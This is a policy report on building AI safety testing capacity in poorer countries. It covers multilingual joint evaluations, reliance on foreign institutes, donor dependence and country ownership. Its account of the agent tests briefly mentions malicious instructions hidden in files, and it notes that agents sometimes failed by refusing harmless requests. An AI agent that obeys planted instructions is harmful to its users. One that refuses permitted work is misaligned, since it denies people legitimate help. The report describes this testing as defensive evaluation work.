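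On average, people judged 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but on privacy both models did worse in English than in some other languages. Kenya graded and analysed the Kiswahili answers, where the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on a single type of harm. A buyer in Nairobi would therefore have much more reason than one in London to care which model a chatbot uses.

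The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which can use tools such as email or a payment system. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of fraud and of leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. A separate strand covered cybersecurity. The exercise added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. Each language had 156 tasks. Some asked the agent to do something harmful, and others hid a malicious instruction in a file the agent had to read. A third group looked harmless but contained a trap, such as a password in one of the tweets the agent was asked to post.

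Kenya did more this time. Besides translating and grading in Kiswahili, its team wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and built the simulated tools the tasks needed. France was the only other country not leading the exercise that contributed new tasks.

The two agents did badly, passing an average of 46 and 23 per cent of the tasks. Some of their failures may not have involved harm, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use its tools.

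Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises, though the reports may leave out some of what participants did. They found none for Canada either, so money isn't the only explanation. They also describe a Kenyan safety institute with a permanent evaluation team but no documented computing power of its own, although the institute's status is unclear.

### What the testers learned about comparing results

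The institutes ran these exercises mainly to improve their methods, and the problems they found are more useful than the scores.

One problem in the second exercise was that the grading model often approved answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. Its grades differed from human grades on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu, but on no more than 5 per cent in Kiswahili. In the third exercise, which used different graders and harder material, disagreement ranged from 15 to 41 per cent, and Kiswahili was among the worst languages. A country that had checked an automatic grader on chatbot answers could therefore make serious mistakes by trusting one to grade agents.

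Some tests also stopped measuring what they were meant to measure when they were used in another country or language. One prompt in the second exercise was meant to test respect for copyright, using T.S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land". The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the poem's copyright had expired in 2016. In the third exercise, translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching software tool, so the tool failed for reasons unrelated to safety.

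The samples were also small, and each result came from a single run. Seah and colleagues point out that a difference of two percentage points between languages amounts to about three tasks. If the 156 tasks were a random sample, a pass rate of 46 per cent would have a margin of error of about eight points either way. A minister should therefore give little weight to a finding that a model was, say, five points safer in French than in Hindi.

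Members have since agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and should include estimates of uncertainty. They like report templates but could not agree on how flexible these should be, according to UK AISI. They also did not settle how much detail to share when it could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

### Regional plans in Southeast Asia and Africa

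Regional bodies could make sharing easier for countries outside the network. Malaysia set up the ASEAN AI Safety Network when it chaired the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in 2025. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises how Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, described the ASEAN network's purpose at a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026. He wanted a permanent institution so that work on AI risks would survive changes of government, with enough enforcement to make standards work in practice and enough expertise to anticipate the next generation of technology. His immediate worries were online fraud, scams and deepfakes.

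These aims are sensible but do not yet amount to a testing programme. The network's best asset may be Singapore, which belongs to ASEAN, led most of the joint testing and publishes its testing software. Its neighbours could start by adding their languages to tests that Singapore already runs. At the same meeting, Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI safety to the rules on how far apart aircraft must fly. She said Singapore could set the distance to keep behind an Airbus A380 only after extensive research on the turbulence it leaves. Airports elsewhere can use such research without repeating it.

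The African plan is more detailed but is still only a proposal. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) proposed a single AI safety institute for the continent. It would test models developed in Africa, study risks there, help national regulators, and seek enough computing power to evaluate the most advanced foreign models. They also proposed benchmarks in more than 25 African languages and a yearly African Union forum whose work would include bargaining with technology companies on behalf of all its members. They looked to companies and non-profits for funding.

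A shared institute makes sense when so few countries have existing work to build on. Segun and colleagues cite a survey of 41 African countries that found activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11. The survey's data end in November 2023, so the number is probably higher now. However, the slow ratification of the medicines treaty shows that a continental body can take a long time to set up. An institute with a few willing members could start sooner.

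### Where the comparison with medicines is weak

Medicines regulators can rely on each other because they have several things that AI testers mostly lack.

| What reliance requires | Medicines | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence to read | A dossier that companies must file by law | Test reports that are often private or leave out the model's name |
| A decision to draw on | Another regulator's approval | Usually none, since most safety institutes don't approve products |
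| The same product | A fixed product, which the company vouches for | Models and systems that vendors can change at any time |
| An assessor of known quality | WHO maturity levels | No agreed scale |

The lack of evidence is the most serious problem. Even the joint exercises don't link scores to named models. Vij and colleagues name the two models they tested but don't say which did better, and Seah and colleagues describe theirs only by size and by whether anyone can download them. Withholding these details may have made cooperation easier, but a health ministry can't use the results to choose between two chatbots. The results also appear late. The network carried out its third exercise in July 2025, and Adan and colleagues found no later one in a search that ran until October 2026. Vendors have replaced their leading models several times since that July exercise.

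Companies voluntarily disclose some information. By February 2026, 25 organisations in nine countries had submitted reports under a code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process. But a company's account of its own safety practices is much less than Egypt requires for a vaccine.

When a government buys an AI system, it could require the vendor to share existing test reports in confidence, state exactly which version the testers used, and give notice before changing it. A large vendor might ignore such terms from one small country but would find it harder to ignore a group of countries buying together. Open-weight models make part of this easier, because a ministry can download the version that another institute tested and keep using it. The ministry would still have to test the finished chatbot, with its own filters and data.

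Local conditions probably matter less for medicines than for chatbots. A drug works much the same way in Nairobi as in London, apart from differences in storage, diet and disease. A chatbot's safeguards can differ a lot between English and Kiswahili, so someone has to test them in each language.

This is the less demanding part of the work. The full English set in the second exercise had 699 prompts, which gives 1,398 answers from two models. At five minutes an answer, one person could grade them all in about 117 hours, or three working weeks. Having a second person grade every answer to catch mistakes would double that, and translation would add more time. But a small team could finish in a couple of months and then reuse the translated prompts on the next model.

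### Whether reliance keeps weak testers weak

Critics worry that a country that relies on others will never learn to do the work itself. A unit that only reads reports may not recognise a bad one. Its best engineers may leave because they want to run tests, and the finance ministry will see little point in paying for skills the country seems to be getting free. If the foreign institute loses its budget or changes direction, the country has nothing to fall back on. The network, for example, dropped "safety" from its name about a year after its founding. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists countering "authoritarian influence" among the American centre's aims in the network, a goal that may not be a priority for a government worried about bad medical advice.

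Supporters reply that scarce staff should do the work that nobody abroad will do. A foreign institute won't find out why a chatbot misunderstands pregnant women in a particular district, or collect complaints from clinics there. A team of four engineers won't have time for this work if it spends the year repeating Singapore's tests.

Experience with medicines partly supports the case for reliance. The first six African regulators to reach level 3 on WHO's scale all use reliance in some form, so it clearly doesn't prevent a regulator from becoming strong. But those six might have become strong without it, and weaker regulators that rely on others may be stuck. WHO's scoring probably helps, because a regulator can take much of the science behind an approval from other regulators but has to inspect local warehouses and track side effects itself, and its overall level falls if it neglects either.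 AI testers have no comparable score that would fall if they neglected local work, and a government could easily treat a foreign report as a reason to employ no testers at all.

A unit can also keep its skills by occasionally repeating an imported test. In the second joint exercise, Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing set-ups to see whether the set-up changed the results. A small team could do the same once a year with an open-weight model. If its results differed from the published ones, the engineers would learn a lot by finding out why.

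## The case that donor funding breeds dependence

Even a unit that takes most of its test results from abroad has to pay a few people every month, and in the poorest countries a donor would probably have to supply much of the money. Sceptics of donor funding think this would harm the unit in the long run by creating donor dependence, a state in which an institution's budget, staff or agenda would collapse or change if outside funding ended. Whole governments can be in this position. According to *Foreign Aid, Institutions, and Governance in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Bräutigam and Knack, 2004), aid in 1999 equalled more than half of government spending in 17 countries in the region, including 99 per cent in Rwanda.

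### How outside money can weaken an agency

A government that depends on taxes has to keep its taxpayers fairly satisfied, which gives it some reason to spend their money well. If it depends on aid, it has to satisfy donors instead, and its citizens may not know what it is spending. In Tanzania, donors paid for more than 30 per cent of government spending in the mid-1990s, but 70 per cent of their money did not appear in the 1996–97 budget, so legislators could hardly ask about it. A donor-funded testing unit would likewise send its progress reports to a foundation or an embassy. It would lose no income by ignoring the legislature or the patients who use the health ministry's chatbot, and it might soften findings that its funder would dislike.

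Donors also hire away the people an agency most needs. One agricultural project in Kenya took seven economists from the civil service by offering them $3,000 to $6,000 a month, when the government was paying about $250. Their old ministry could not replace them at that salary. In *The siren song of technical assistance*, Ohlbaum (2015), a former official of USAID, the American aid agency, describes people with doctorates and law degrees working as drivers and translators for aid agencies because those jobs pay better than their own professions. AI engineers are even scarcer than economists, although banks and software companies would compete for them whether or not donors did.

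A donor can avoid poaching officials by topping up their pay in their current jobs. This keeps a team together while the project runs. When the project ends, an engineer's pay drops to the civil service rate, and by then the engineer has the experience that other employers want. Africa's economic crisis in the 1980s showed how badly a fall in pay can damage an office, although aid did not cause it. By 1983, the salaries of Ghana's most senior civil servants had fallen to 11 per cent of their 1975 value. In Sierra Leone, unpaid staff left government offices to sell cigarettes on street corners or grow food.

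Having many small donors causes a different problem, because each wants meetings, reports and a project visit. Senior officials in Ghana each spent as much as 44 weeks a year on donors' supervision visits. Bräutigam and Knack describe another country, which they don't name, where a donor study in 1989 recommended cutting 800 aid projects to 300 or 400, but three years later there were 2,000. World Bank evaluators found in 2005 that even a single donor could fragment its work. The Bank had lent some $9 billion over ten years for public sector capacity in Africa, and had designed and managed most of this support one project at a time.

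Finally, governments may spend less of their own money. If a foundation is paying for AI testing, a sensible finance minister will move the testing budget to something else, such as nurses. That may be a good use of the money, but it leaves the testing unit with nothing when the foundation leaves. Governments that receive aid can also collect less tax, since taxes are unpopular and hard to collect. Between the mid-1970s and the late 1990s, average tax revenue rose from 16.5 to 21.1 per cent of GDP in middle-income countries and fell from 17 to 14.3 per cent in low-income ones, which generally received more aid. Aid workers and their imported vehicles are also usually exempt from tax. At one point, foreign experts in Tanzania cost donors $200 million, twice the government's wage bill.

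*Aid Dependence and Governance* (2000) sets out many of the same mechanisms but says that governments and donors don't always act on these incentives. South Korea, Taiwan and Botswana all used large amounts of aid to strengthen their civil services. Even Bräutigam and Knack, whose work sceptics often cite, didn't want donors to cut aid to Africa. They thought many countries needed more aid, delivered differently.

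### What cross-country studies found

Bräutigam and Knack tested whether these problems add up to worse government by comparing 32 African countries between 1982 and 1997. They measured the quality of government with an 18-point index that combined a commercial risk service's ratings of corruption, bureaucratic quality and the rule of law. They checked whether countries that received more aid as a share of national income had done worse, after allowing for economic growth, population growth, political violence and each country's starting score.

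In the simplest version of the analysis, an extra 17 percentage points of aid as a share of national income was associated with a loss of one point on the index of government quality. Those 17 points are roughly the gap between Botswana, where aid was about 5 per cent of national income, and Zambia, where it was 22 per cent. When the analysis corrected for the possibility that bad government attracts aid, 12 extra points were associated with the same loss. Tax revenue was also lower, by about a third of a percentage point of GDP for each extra point of aid.

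These effects are modest, and the average country's index rose by 1.2 points over the period. Heavily aided countries generally improved less than otherwise similar ones, which does not show that aid ruined them. The simplest estimate is also not statistically significant by the usual standard, although the corrected one is. The tax result rests on just 24 countries, including Sudan, whose recorded tax revenue fell from 81 per cent of GDP to 6.8 per cent. The 81 per cent figure is hard to believe, and one bad number could matter a lot in such a small sample.

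When the researchers split the period at 1990, they found a clear negative relationship only in the earlier years. After that, donors began to care more about the quality of government, and the end of the Cold War gave them less reason to support corrupt allies. But the difference between the two periods was too small to be statistically reliable.

In *Donor fragmentation and bureaucratic quality in aid recipients*, Knack and Rahman (2007) use a simple model of how a donor decides how many government administrators to hire for its projects. A donor with most of the projects in a country hires fewer because its projects suffer if the civil service deteriorates. A donor with a small share loses little by hiring the best administrators, since other donors bear most of the harm. Donors also hire fewer when they care about each other's projects. Consistent with this model, bureaucratic quality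 tended to decline between 1982 and 2001 in countries where many donors each had a small share of the aid.

*Does foreign aid harm political institutions?* (Jones and Tarp, 2015) provides the main evidence against this view. Jones and Tarp studied 104 countries from 1983 to 2010, using the average of five measures of political institutions, which covered democracy, checks on leaders' decisions, limits on executive power, judicial independence, and freedom from political terror. A rise in aid of one percentage point of GDP was associated with an increase in this average of about 2 per cent of a standard deviation in the following four years. The long-run estimates were mostly between 5 and 8 per cent of a standard deviation.

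Most of this gain came from governance aid, which pays for work such as public administration and human rights and made up only about a tenth of total aid. Each percentage point of GDP received steadily in governance aid was associated with a long-run improvement in institutions of 20 to 50 per cent of a standard deviation. Aid for industry, farming and infrastructure had no clear relationship with institutions, and in some versions of the analysis the relationship was negative. *Does foreign aid undermine political institutions?*, a shorter account by the same researchers, calls the idea that aid makes governments less responsive by replacing taxes a "simplistic story".

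| Study | Countries and years | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bräutigam and Knack | 32 in sub-Saharan Africa, 1982–97 | Corruption, bureaucratic quality, rule of law | Worse with more aid |
| Knack and Rahman | Aid recipients worldwide, 1982–2001 | Bureaucratic quality | Worse with more fragmented aid |
| Jones and Tarp | 104 countries, 1983–2010 | Democracy, limits on leaders, courts, political terror | Slightly better with more aid |

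The results conflict less than they seem to, because a country can hold fair elections while its ministries barely function. For an AI testing unit, the quality of the ministries probably matters more. Jones and Tarp left bureaucratic quality and corruption out of their measure because the data were patchy in developing countries. They also suggested, tentatively, that aid might do more for the formal structure of institutions than for their behavior, which is the pattern isomorphic mimicry would produce.

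### Why cause is hard to establish

The way donors allocate aid can distort estimates of its effects in either direction. If donors send more money to countries whose governments are getting worse, aid will look harmful even if it helps, but if they reward governments that are improving, it will look helpful even if it does nothing. Bourguignon and Gunning (2016) survey research on both directions in *Foreign Aid and Governance*. They note that aid can improve institutions when donors attach conditions that work, but that its unintended effects are typically negative, such as encouraging people to compete for a share of the money. War can also make aid look harmful, because it attracts emergency aid while wrecking institutions.

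Economists try to get around this by finding a factor that affects how much aid a country gets but has no other connection to the quality of its government. They then look only at the part of aid that this factor explains. Bräutigam and Knack used colonial history and population, income and infant mortality at the start of the period. Small countries, for example, receive more aid per person, and former colonies get help from the countries that once ruled them.

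These factors predict aid very well, but they could easily affect government in other ways. A country that was poor in 1982 could afford fewer trained accountants in 1997, whatever donors did, and Belgian rule affected former colonies in many ways besides giving them a claim on Belgian aid. Bräutigam and Knack ran standard statistical tests for this problem and their factors passed, but Jones and Tarp doubt that anyone can find a fully convincing factor of this kind. They used several methods instead and got broadly similar answers, but didn't claim to have proved cause.

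Broich, Szirmai and Thomsson found that foreign aid mattered less than deeper historical experience in explaining recent changes in the quality of African bureaucracies. If history also affects which countries receive aid, a study that leaves it out may attribute to aid weaknesses that began centuries ago.

The cross-country evidence doesn't support a general rule that aid harms institutions, but it doesn't rule out serious harm in heavily aided countries whose institutions are weak. The individual mechanisms are better supported. For example, it is clear without a regression why a Kenyan economist would leave a $250 job for a $3,000 one.

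### The joint Scandinavian evaluation

Studies of particular programmes are more useful for planning a testing unit. The largest that bears on dependence is Danida's *Joint Scandinavian Evaluation of Support to Capacity Development* (2016), which combines evaluations of work by the Danish, Norwegian and Swedish aid agencies. It took about 28 months. The three teams screened 100 projects and programmes, reviewed the documents of 49 in more depth, and studied 33 in nine countries: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cambodia, Kenya, Malawi, Mozambique, Nepal, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. Nearly all of the work was with public bodies.

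The teams tested a theory that such aid gets better results if donors adapt their help to the country, local people accept the donor's role, aid also reaches groups that demand better services, and everyone pays attention to results. Two other consultants then compared the three reports and identified what they had in common. The teams had collected and analysed their evidence differently, which made the comparison harder than it should have been.

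All three evaluations found that the support had improved capacity in several cases. In Norway's sample of 19 cases, the evaluators judged that its contribution to the changes they saw was crucial in eight, useful but not crucial in six, and limited or absent in two. They had too little data to judge the other three. The eight cases where Norway's contribution was crucial included a medical college in Malawi, a fisheries university in Vietnam and the oil and gas sector in Mozambique. In Nepal, an energy agency that Denmark supported brought solar power, better stoves and other alternatives to more than a million households.

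The evidence for these gains is weaker than it sounds. Few projects had defined what capacity they wanted to create, so when an organisation performed better, the evaluators often assumed that its capacity had grown. Danida's synthesis calls this assumption contested. A stove programme, for example, can reach a million homes because its subsidy was generous rather than because capacity grew. The Danish team called good results in a sector "circumstantial evidence" of capacity.

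Every project studied focused mainly on individual knowledge and skills, although the stated goals were usually about whole institutions. Denmark gave the least attention to organisations themselves, and Norway and Sweden gave relatively little to the laws and incentives around them. The Norwegian team found cases where donors had concentrated on training and neglected wider problems in the organisation. It also found agencies that took all their help from a Norwegian twinning partner, even when somebody local knew more about a subject and, in some cases, would have charged less. A testing unit twinned with a single safety institute could easily become dependent in the same way.

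The evaluators were much less confident that the gains would last. They identified two main threats, unstable finance and the loss of skilled staff.

Finances were weakest in low-income countries and in work that brings in no revenue. Norway's help had been crucial to an agricultural university in Malawi, which tried to prepare for losing it by starting a commercial farm, but the farm largely failed. The university also needed to cut support staff and persuade academics to hand over part of their consultancy fees, and had not managed either. The evaluators thought its gains were unlikely to survive if Norway and other donors left. Oil and gas agencies had much better prospects because their industry makes money, but a unit that tests health chatbots in a poor country looks more like the university.

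Staff left because training had made them attractive to other employers. Some projects tried to keep them by offering further education or chances to earn extra income. Others made qualifications harder to use elsewhere, and one project changed its postgraduate medical training so that working abroad became less attractive and less feasible. The change may have kept doctors from leaving, but it did so by making their qualifications less valuable to them. The same approach would be nearly impossible with AI testers, because any software company can use their skills.

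The three agencies' own guidelines called for exit strategies explaining how the work would continue without agency support, but the evaluators found no explicit strategies of this kind in the projects they studied. As in most aid evaluations, however, their doubts about whether results would last are predictions rather than observations of what collapsed.

### When the money stops

A donor can also leave far faster than any exit strategy would allow. Ohlbaum complained in 2015 that American funding turned on and off like a tap. In January 2025, the US government froze almost all foreign aid, and in March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that it was cancelling 83 per cent of USAID's programmes. Britain said in February 2025 that it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027. In early 2026, American legislators agreed on about $50 billion for foreign assistance,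 more than the president had wanted. But agencies that had already closed or lost their staff could not simply resume their work.

Technical services stopped too. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, an American-funded service that predicts food crises, went offline within about two weeks of the freeze and did not return for months. The Demographic and Health Surveys programme, which over four decades had helped about 90 countries measure things like child mortality and vaccination, also stopped. National statistics offices did much of its fieldwork, but an American contractor supported them with sampling, questionnaires and data processing. The Gates Foundation later provided some interim money. Rubio's figure counts cancelled programmes and doesn't measure how many local technical bodies closed or shrank, but these two cases show that decades of useful work offer little protection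 against funding cuts.

### A fifteen-person unit loses its donor

Suppose an AI testing unit has 15 staff and costs $900,000 a year, and a donor pays 80 per cent of that. The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not adjusted for inflation.

The government pays each of the 15 staff a civil service salary of $12,000, or $180,000 in total. The donor adds $24,000 per person to match salaries at local software companies, or $360,000 in total. The donor also spends $360,000 on computing, translators, graders and the office.

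In a sudden exit, the donor gives 60 days' notice. The unit still has 15 posts and $180,000, but everyone's pay falls by two-thirds and the unit has no money to run tests. The best engineers find other jobs within weeks. If ten people leave in the first six months and a hiring freeze prevents the government from replacing them, the unit has five staff, $60,000 in salaries and no computing budget. The unspent $120,000 goes back to the finance ministry.

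The government could do better with the same $180,000 by keeping four people at their full $36,000 salaries and spending the remaining $36,000 on small tests of open-weight models. But it would have to dismiss 11 civil servants and pay the rest three times the normal rate, which few governments could arrange in 60 days.

In a five-year taper, the donor reduces its payment by $120,000 each year, and the government raises its share by $60,000 a year. The unit earns some fees from the second year and shrinks to ten people, mostly by not replacing those who leave.

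| Year | Donor | Government | Fees | Total | Total if the government's share never rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $720,000 | $180,000 | $0 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| 1 | $600,000 | $240,000 | $0 | $840,000 | $780,000 |
| 2 | $480,000 | $300,000 | $20,000 | $800,000 | $680,000 |
| 3 | $360,000 | $360,000 | $40,000 | $760,000 | $580,000 |
| 4 | $240,000 | $420,000 | $60,000 | $720,000 | $480,000 |
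| 5 | $120,000 | $480,000 | $80,000 | $680,000 | $380,000 |
| 6 | $0 | $540,000 | $100,000 | $640,000 | $280,000 |

By the sixth year, the unit can pay ten people properly and has $280,000 left for tests and other costs. The donor has spent $1.8 million over the five years, half of what full funding would have cost.

All of this depends on the government tripling its contribution. If it never pays more than $180,000, the unit ends up with $280,000, enough for perhaps five people and $100,000 of running costs. The taper will then have mainly postponed the loss, though the unit will still be better off than after a sudden exit, because its managers will have had five years to decide which people and tests matter most.

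The donor could insist that the government pay its share each year before the next instalment arrives. But if the government misses a payment and the donor stops paying too, the donor causes the sudden exit it was trying to avoid. If the donor keeps paying, the government learns that the condition is not enforced. Bräutigam and Knack point out that aid officials suffer no penalty when their projects fail, so they will usually be tempted to keep paying. A milder rule might work better, such as cutting the donor's next payment by the amount the government failed to provide.

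### Ways to reduce dependence

The simplest remedy is to give the unit a line in the government's own budget from the first year, even if the amount starts small. This makes the unit visible to legislators and makes someone in the finance ministry responsible for it. But a budget line is only a promise to pay, and the money may not arrive as cash. When Zambia limited its spending to the cash it had raised, officials got around the limit by giving suppliers and government workers promissory notes. A donor should therefore check how much money has reached the unit and how late it arrived.

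Charging for tests would make the unit less dependent on the donor and the finance ministry. In the example, 25 tests a year at $4,000 each would bring in the full $100,000. Some Danish-supported programmes covered part of their running costs by charging users. But companies will pay for a test only if they need it to make a sale, so the government first has to require one, at least for the products it buys. In a small market, vendors may decide the sale isn't worth the fee. The unit would also have a reason to prefer easy commercial tests to testing the chatbot that worries midwives, and it might hesitate to fail a regular customer.

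An endowment is a fund that the unit invests, spending only part of the return. If the unit could safely spend 4 per cent of the fund each year, it would need $16 million to produce $640,000 a year, nearly nine times the cost of the taper. Few donors would give that much to a unit with no track record, and they would probably be right not to. An endowment of $5 million would yield $200,000 a year, enough for four testers and some computing. This could be a good way to protect a team that has already proved useful. But it wouldn't do much for accountability, because a unit with a guaranteed income can ignore the public as easily as one with a generous donor.

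The unit could also be part of an existing agency, such as a standards authority, an audit office or a health regulator. If sharing the agency's lawyers, accounts and premises saved $60,000 a year, that would cover one of the government's annual increases in the taper. Testers could also be promoted within the agency, which should persuade some of them to stay. Eswatini's safety centre, led by its standards authority, has this advantage. However, the host might move the engineers to whatever is urgent that month, and its pay scale might be far too low for them. Before choosing a host, a donor should find out whether it can pay specialists more and whether its other staff would accept this.

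At little cost, donors could agree on a ceiling for local salaries so that they stop bidding against ministries for staff, and could accept one annual report instead of five. To help a country evaluate development projects, Ohlbaum suggests giving its professional evaluation association long-term money for its own plan and letting it buy training wherever it finds the best value. An AI testing unit with this kind of support could hire a Kenyan or Brazilian trainer as easily as a British one, and would spend less time applying for grants.

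A donor that can't promise five years of funding should probably not pay salaries. It could instead pay for native speakers to translate test questions, for a lawyer to draft a clause on access to vendors' logs, or for a one-off test before a large purchase. The country would still have the questions and the clause after the donor left, and nobody would have given up a permanent job to produce them.

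## Who decides what gets tested

A donor that pays for a testing unit usually has views on what it should test. Yet nearly everyone agrees that the partner country should own the work, even if they disagree about advisers, local problem-solving or donors' money. They can agree easily because "ownership" has several meanings, some of which require nothing of a donor.

### Four meanings of ownership

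A government may own a plan in that it agreed to the plan, wrote it, is paying for it, or is free to refuse it.

Staff at a digital ministry might be worried mostly about software that wrongly cuts people off from welfare payments, and the ministry might have no plan for an AI safety institute. A month later, it hears that a foundation is offering $3 million for such institutes, and the minister writes to ask for one.

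The minister's letter asking for the institute is weak evidence that the country wanted one, because few ministers turn down $3 million. But if ownership means agreement, the request is enough to make the institute the country's own, and the foundation can show the letter to anyone who doubts it.

Who wrote the proposal is better evidence of who decided what gets tested. If the foundation's consultant supplied it and the ministry only added the country's name, the ministry didn't really write it. Ministry staff starting from a blank page would probably have mentioned the welfare software. However, officials who deal with donors learn what donors like, and may fill a proposal with biological weapons risks without being told to.

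The ministry could instead offer to pay a fifth of the cost. This is harder to fake than enthusiasm, because the ministry has to take the money from something else. But a poor government may badly want a test that it can't afford, and a ministry can meet its share on paper by counting the value of an office that was already empty.

The best way to tell who decides what gets tested is to ask whether the ministry could say no. Suppose the foundation wants the institute to spend half its time testing whether new models could help someone make a biological weapon. If the ministry can decline that half and keep the rest of the money, its agreement to the remaining work is strong evidence that it wants that work done. If declining would lose it all the money, it will probably agree to the whole package.

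Outsiders rarely learn whether a ministry wants an institute, since a ministry that expects to lose a grant won't risk objecting. The foundation could find out by letting the ministry choose between spending the same $3 million on an institute, an audit of the welfare software or a team in the health regulator. If the ministry still chose the institute, that would be much better evidence that it wanted one. Even if the ministry first asked for the institute only to get the money, the foundation needn't turn it away, because offices that begin this way sometimes become useful, but it shouldn't treat the letter as proof of a national priority.

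### What the Paris Declaration changed

Donors and partner countries tried to put ownership into practice in the Paris Declaration (OECD, 2005), in which they committed to five principles. Partner countries would lead (ownership). Donors would follow those countries' strategies and use their systems (alignment), and would coordinate with each other (harmonisation). Both sides would manage aid for results and answer to each other for progress.

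In the part on ownership, partner countries promised to write national development strategies after wide consultation, turn them into programmes with budgets, and take the lead in coordinating aid. Donors made one promise, to respect this leadership and help strengthen countries' ability to exercise it.

The signatories also agreed on 12 indicators, with targets for 2010. They measured ownership by the share of countries with an operational development strategy, meaning one with clear priorities and a link to the budget. That is a reasonable measure of whether a government has written a plan, but none of the 12 indicators showed how often a government turned down projects or whether it was able to.

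The OECD's *Aid Effectiveness 2005–10* (2011) gives the results for 78 countries, which together received about three-quarters of core aid to developing countries. Donors and partner countries had met one of the 13 targets the OECD could assess. The indicators in the table are only the nearest matches to the four meanings of ownership. In particular, aid that appears in a government's budget is still the donor's money, although legislators can see it.

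| Meaning of ownership | Nearest indicator | Target for 2010 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to the plan | Technical co-operation in coordinated programmes that fit national strategies | 50% | 57% |
| Writing it | Countries with an operational development strategy | 75% | 37% |
| Paying for it | Aid for government that appears in the government's budget | 85% | 41% |
| Being able to refuse it | None | None | None |

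The one success was in the first row. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, described it as donors keeping their promise to talk more to each other. Even there, the OECD found that support for capacity often still reflected what donors had to offer rather than what countries needed, so donors can coordinate well and still provide training that nobody requested.

Partner countries appear to have changed more than donors. The share with sound national strategies more than tripled between 2005 and 2010 but remained far below the target. Donors used countries' own financial systems slightly more, but didn't consistently increase their use of systems that had become more reliable. Among donors, Denmark met seven of its targets, Britain three and the United States one, according to InDepthNews' *Aid Effectiveness Falls Short of Commitments*.

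An independent team reached a similar conclusion in *The Evaluation of the Paris Declaration* (2011), which draws on more than 50 studies in 22 partner countries and 18 donor agencies. With some striking exceptions, donors had shown less commitment than partner countries to changing their own systems, even though donors had easier changes to make and more capacity to make them. For example, the evaluators rated simplifying donors' own procedures as a task of limited difficulty, but most donors had moved slowly on it. Many wanted partner countries to comply first.

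Ownership had advanced further than the other four principles, but the progress was mostly in writing plans. Almost all of the country studies found a reasonably robust national strategy. Only about a third found that governments had clearly strengthened the detailed sector and regional plans, and the links to spending, needed to guide donors' choices. In seven of 21 countries, priorities were too vague to stop donors from "cherry picking" among them. In Bangladesh, the government consulted widely on its national strategy, but donors often started technical assistance projects without consulting the people involved.

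These findings need some caution because participation was voluntary, the evaluators looked at donors in less depth than at countries, and neither the World Bank nor the European Commission took part directly. In *Paris Declaration country evaluations*, Songco, Holvoet and Inberg (2012) reviewed the country studies and found them comparable enough, but thought the evidence in several was too weak to justify including them in the synthesis. Still, the OECD used a separate survey and reached much the same view of who had changed.

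Later monitoring shows little sign that donors have caught up. The OECD's *Making Development Co‑operation More Effective Progress Report 2026*, based on reports from 44 governments and 93 development partners, found that almost all of the governments had a national development plan. But donors' use of countries' own targets and indicators had stagnated, and their use of countries' data and systems was low and falling. The share of aid that appeared in national budgets fell from 61 per cent in 2018 to 41 per cent in 2026, though some of that fall may reflect which countries took part. Governments also had shortcomings, with only about half publishing reports on progress under their plans.

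It is less clear how much ownership improves results. The evaluators found plausible evidence that Paris-style reforms had helped in health, the sector they studied most closely, but couldn't say much about other fields. The IMF's evaluators called ownership the main factor in success without having measured it. Another evaluation concluded that donors in southern Sudan had applied principles such as ownership at the expense of knowing what was happening there, which suggests that donors still need to learn about a country when they follow its government's lead.

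The clearest lesson for AI testing is that a national AI strategy offers weak protection against a donor's agenda, because most such strategies are broad enough to justify almost any test. A donor would find it much harder to cherry-pick from a list of six named systems, ranked in the order the government wants to test them.

### Frontier risks and systems already in use

The sharpest disagreement is over whether to test mainly the most capable new models, often called frontier models, or AI systems that already affect people. Funders of AI safety institutes tend to stress the severe dangers frontier models might pose. These include helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and loss of control, where operators can't stop an AI system from acting against their wishes.

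A funder has good reason to bring this agenda with it. An engineered disease would cross borders and might do the most damage where hospitals are weakest. A government that starts from local complaints would also tend to overlook this threat. The funder is also entitled to have a purpose, just as a malaria charity can decline to build roads even if a minister would prefer them.

An example with invented numbers shows why such funders may be unmoved by more visible problems. If AI brought a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a pandemic that killed ten million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year. People who study these risks disagree about both the probability and the death toll by far more than a factor of ten. But a funder who believed anything close to these numbers could reasonably put this risk ahead of a faulty welfare system.

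The critics point to harm that testers could look for today. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, looked for published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than 20 from the past decade, and no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Other researchers had documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the new safety institutes won't close this gap because their mandates leave out monitoring after release and effects on the people these systems score.

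One of their own audits is an example of what such institutes could miss. Between 2019 and 2020, their organisation, Eticas, examined a model that a Latin American government used to find children at risk. The model scored 3.9 million children using 280 pieces of information about them and their families, and suggested alerts for the highest-scoring 5 per cent. It isn't a frontier model or a chatbot, so a laboratory that tests only advanced chatbots and agents would have no reason to examine it.

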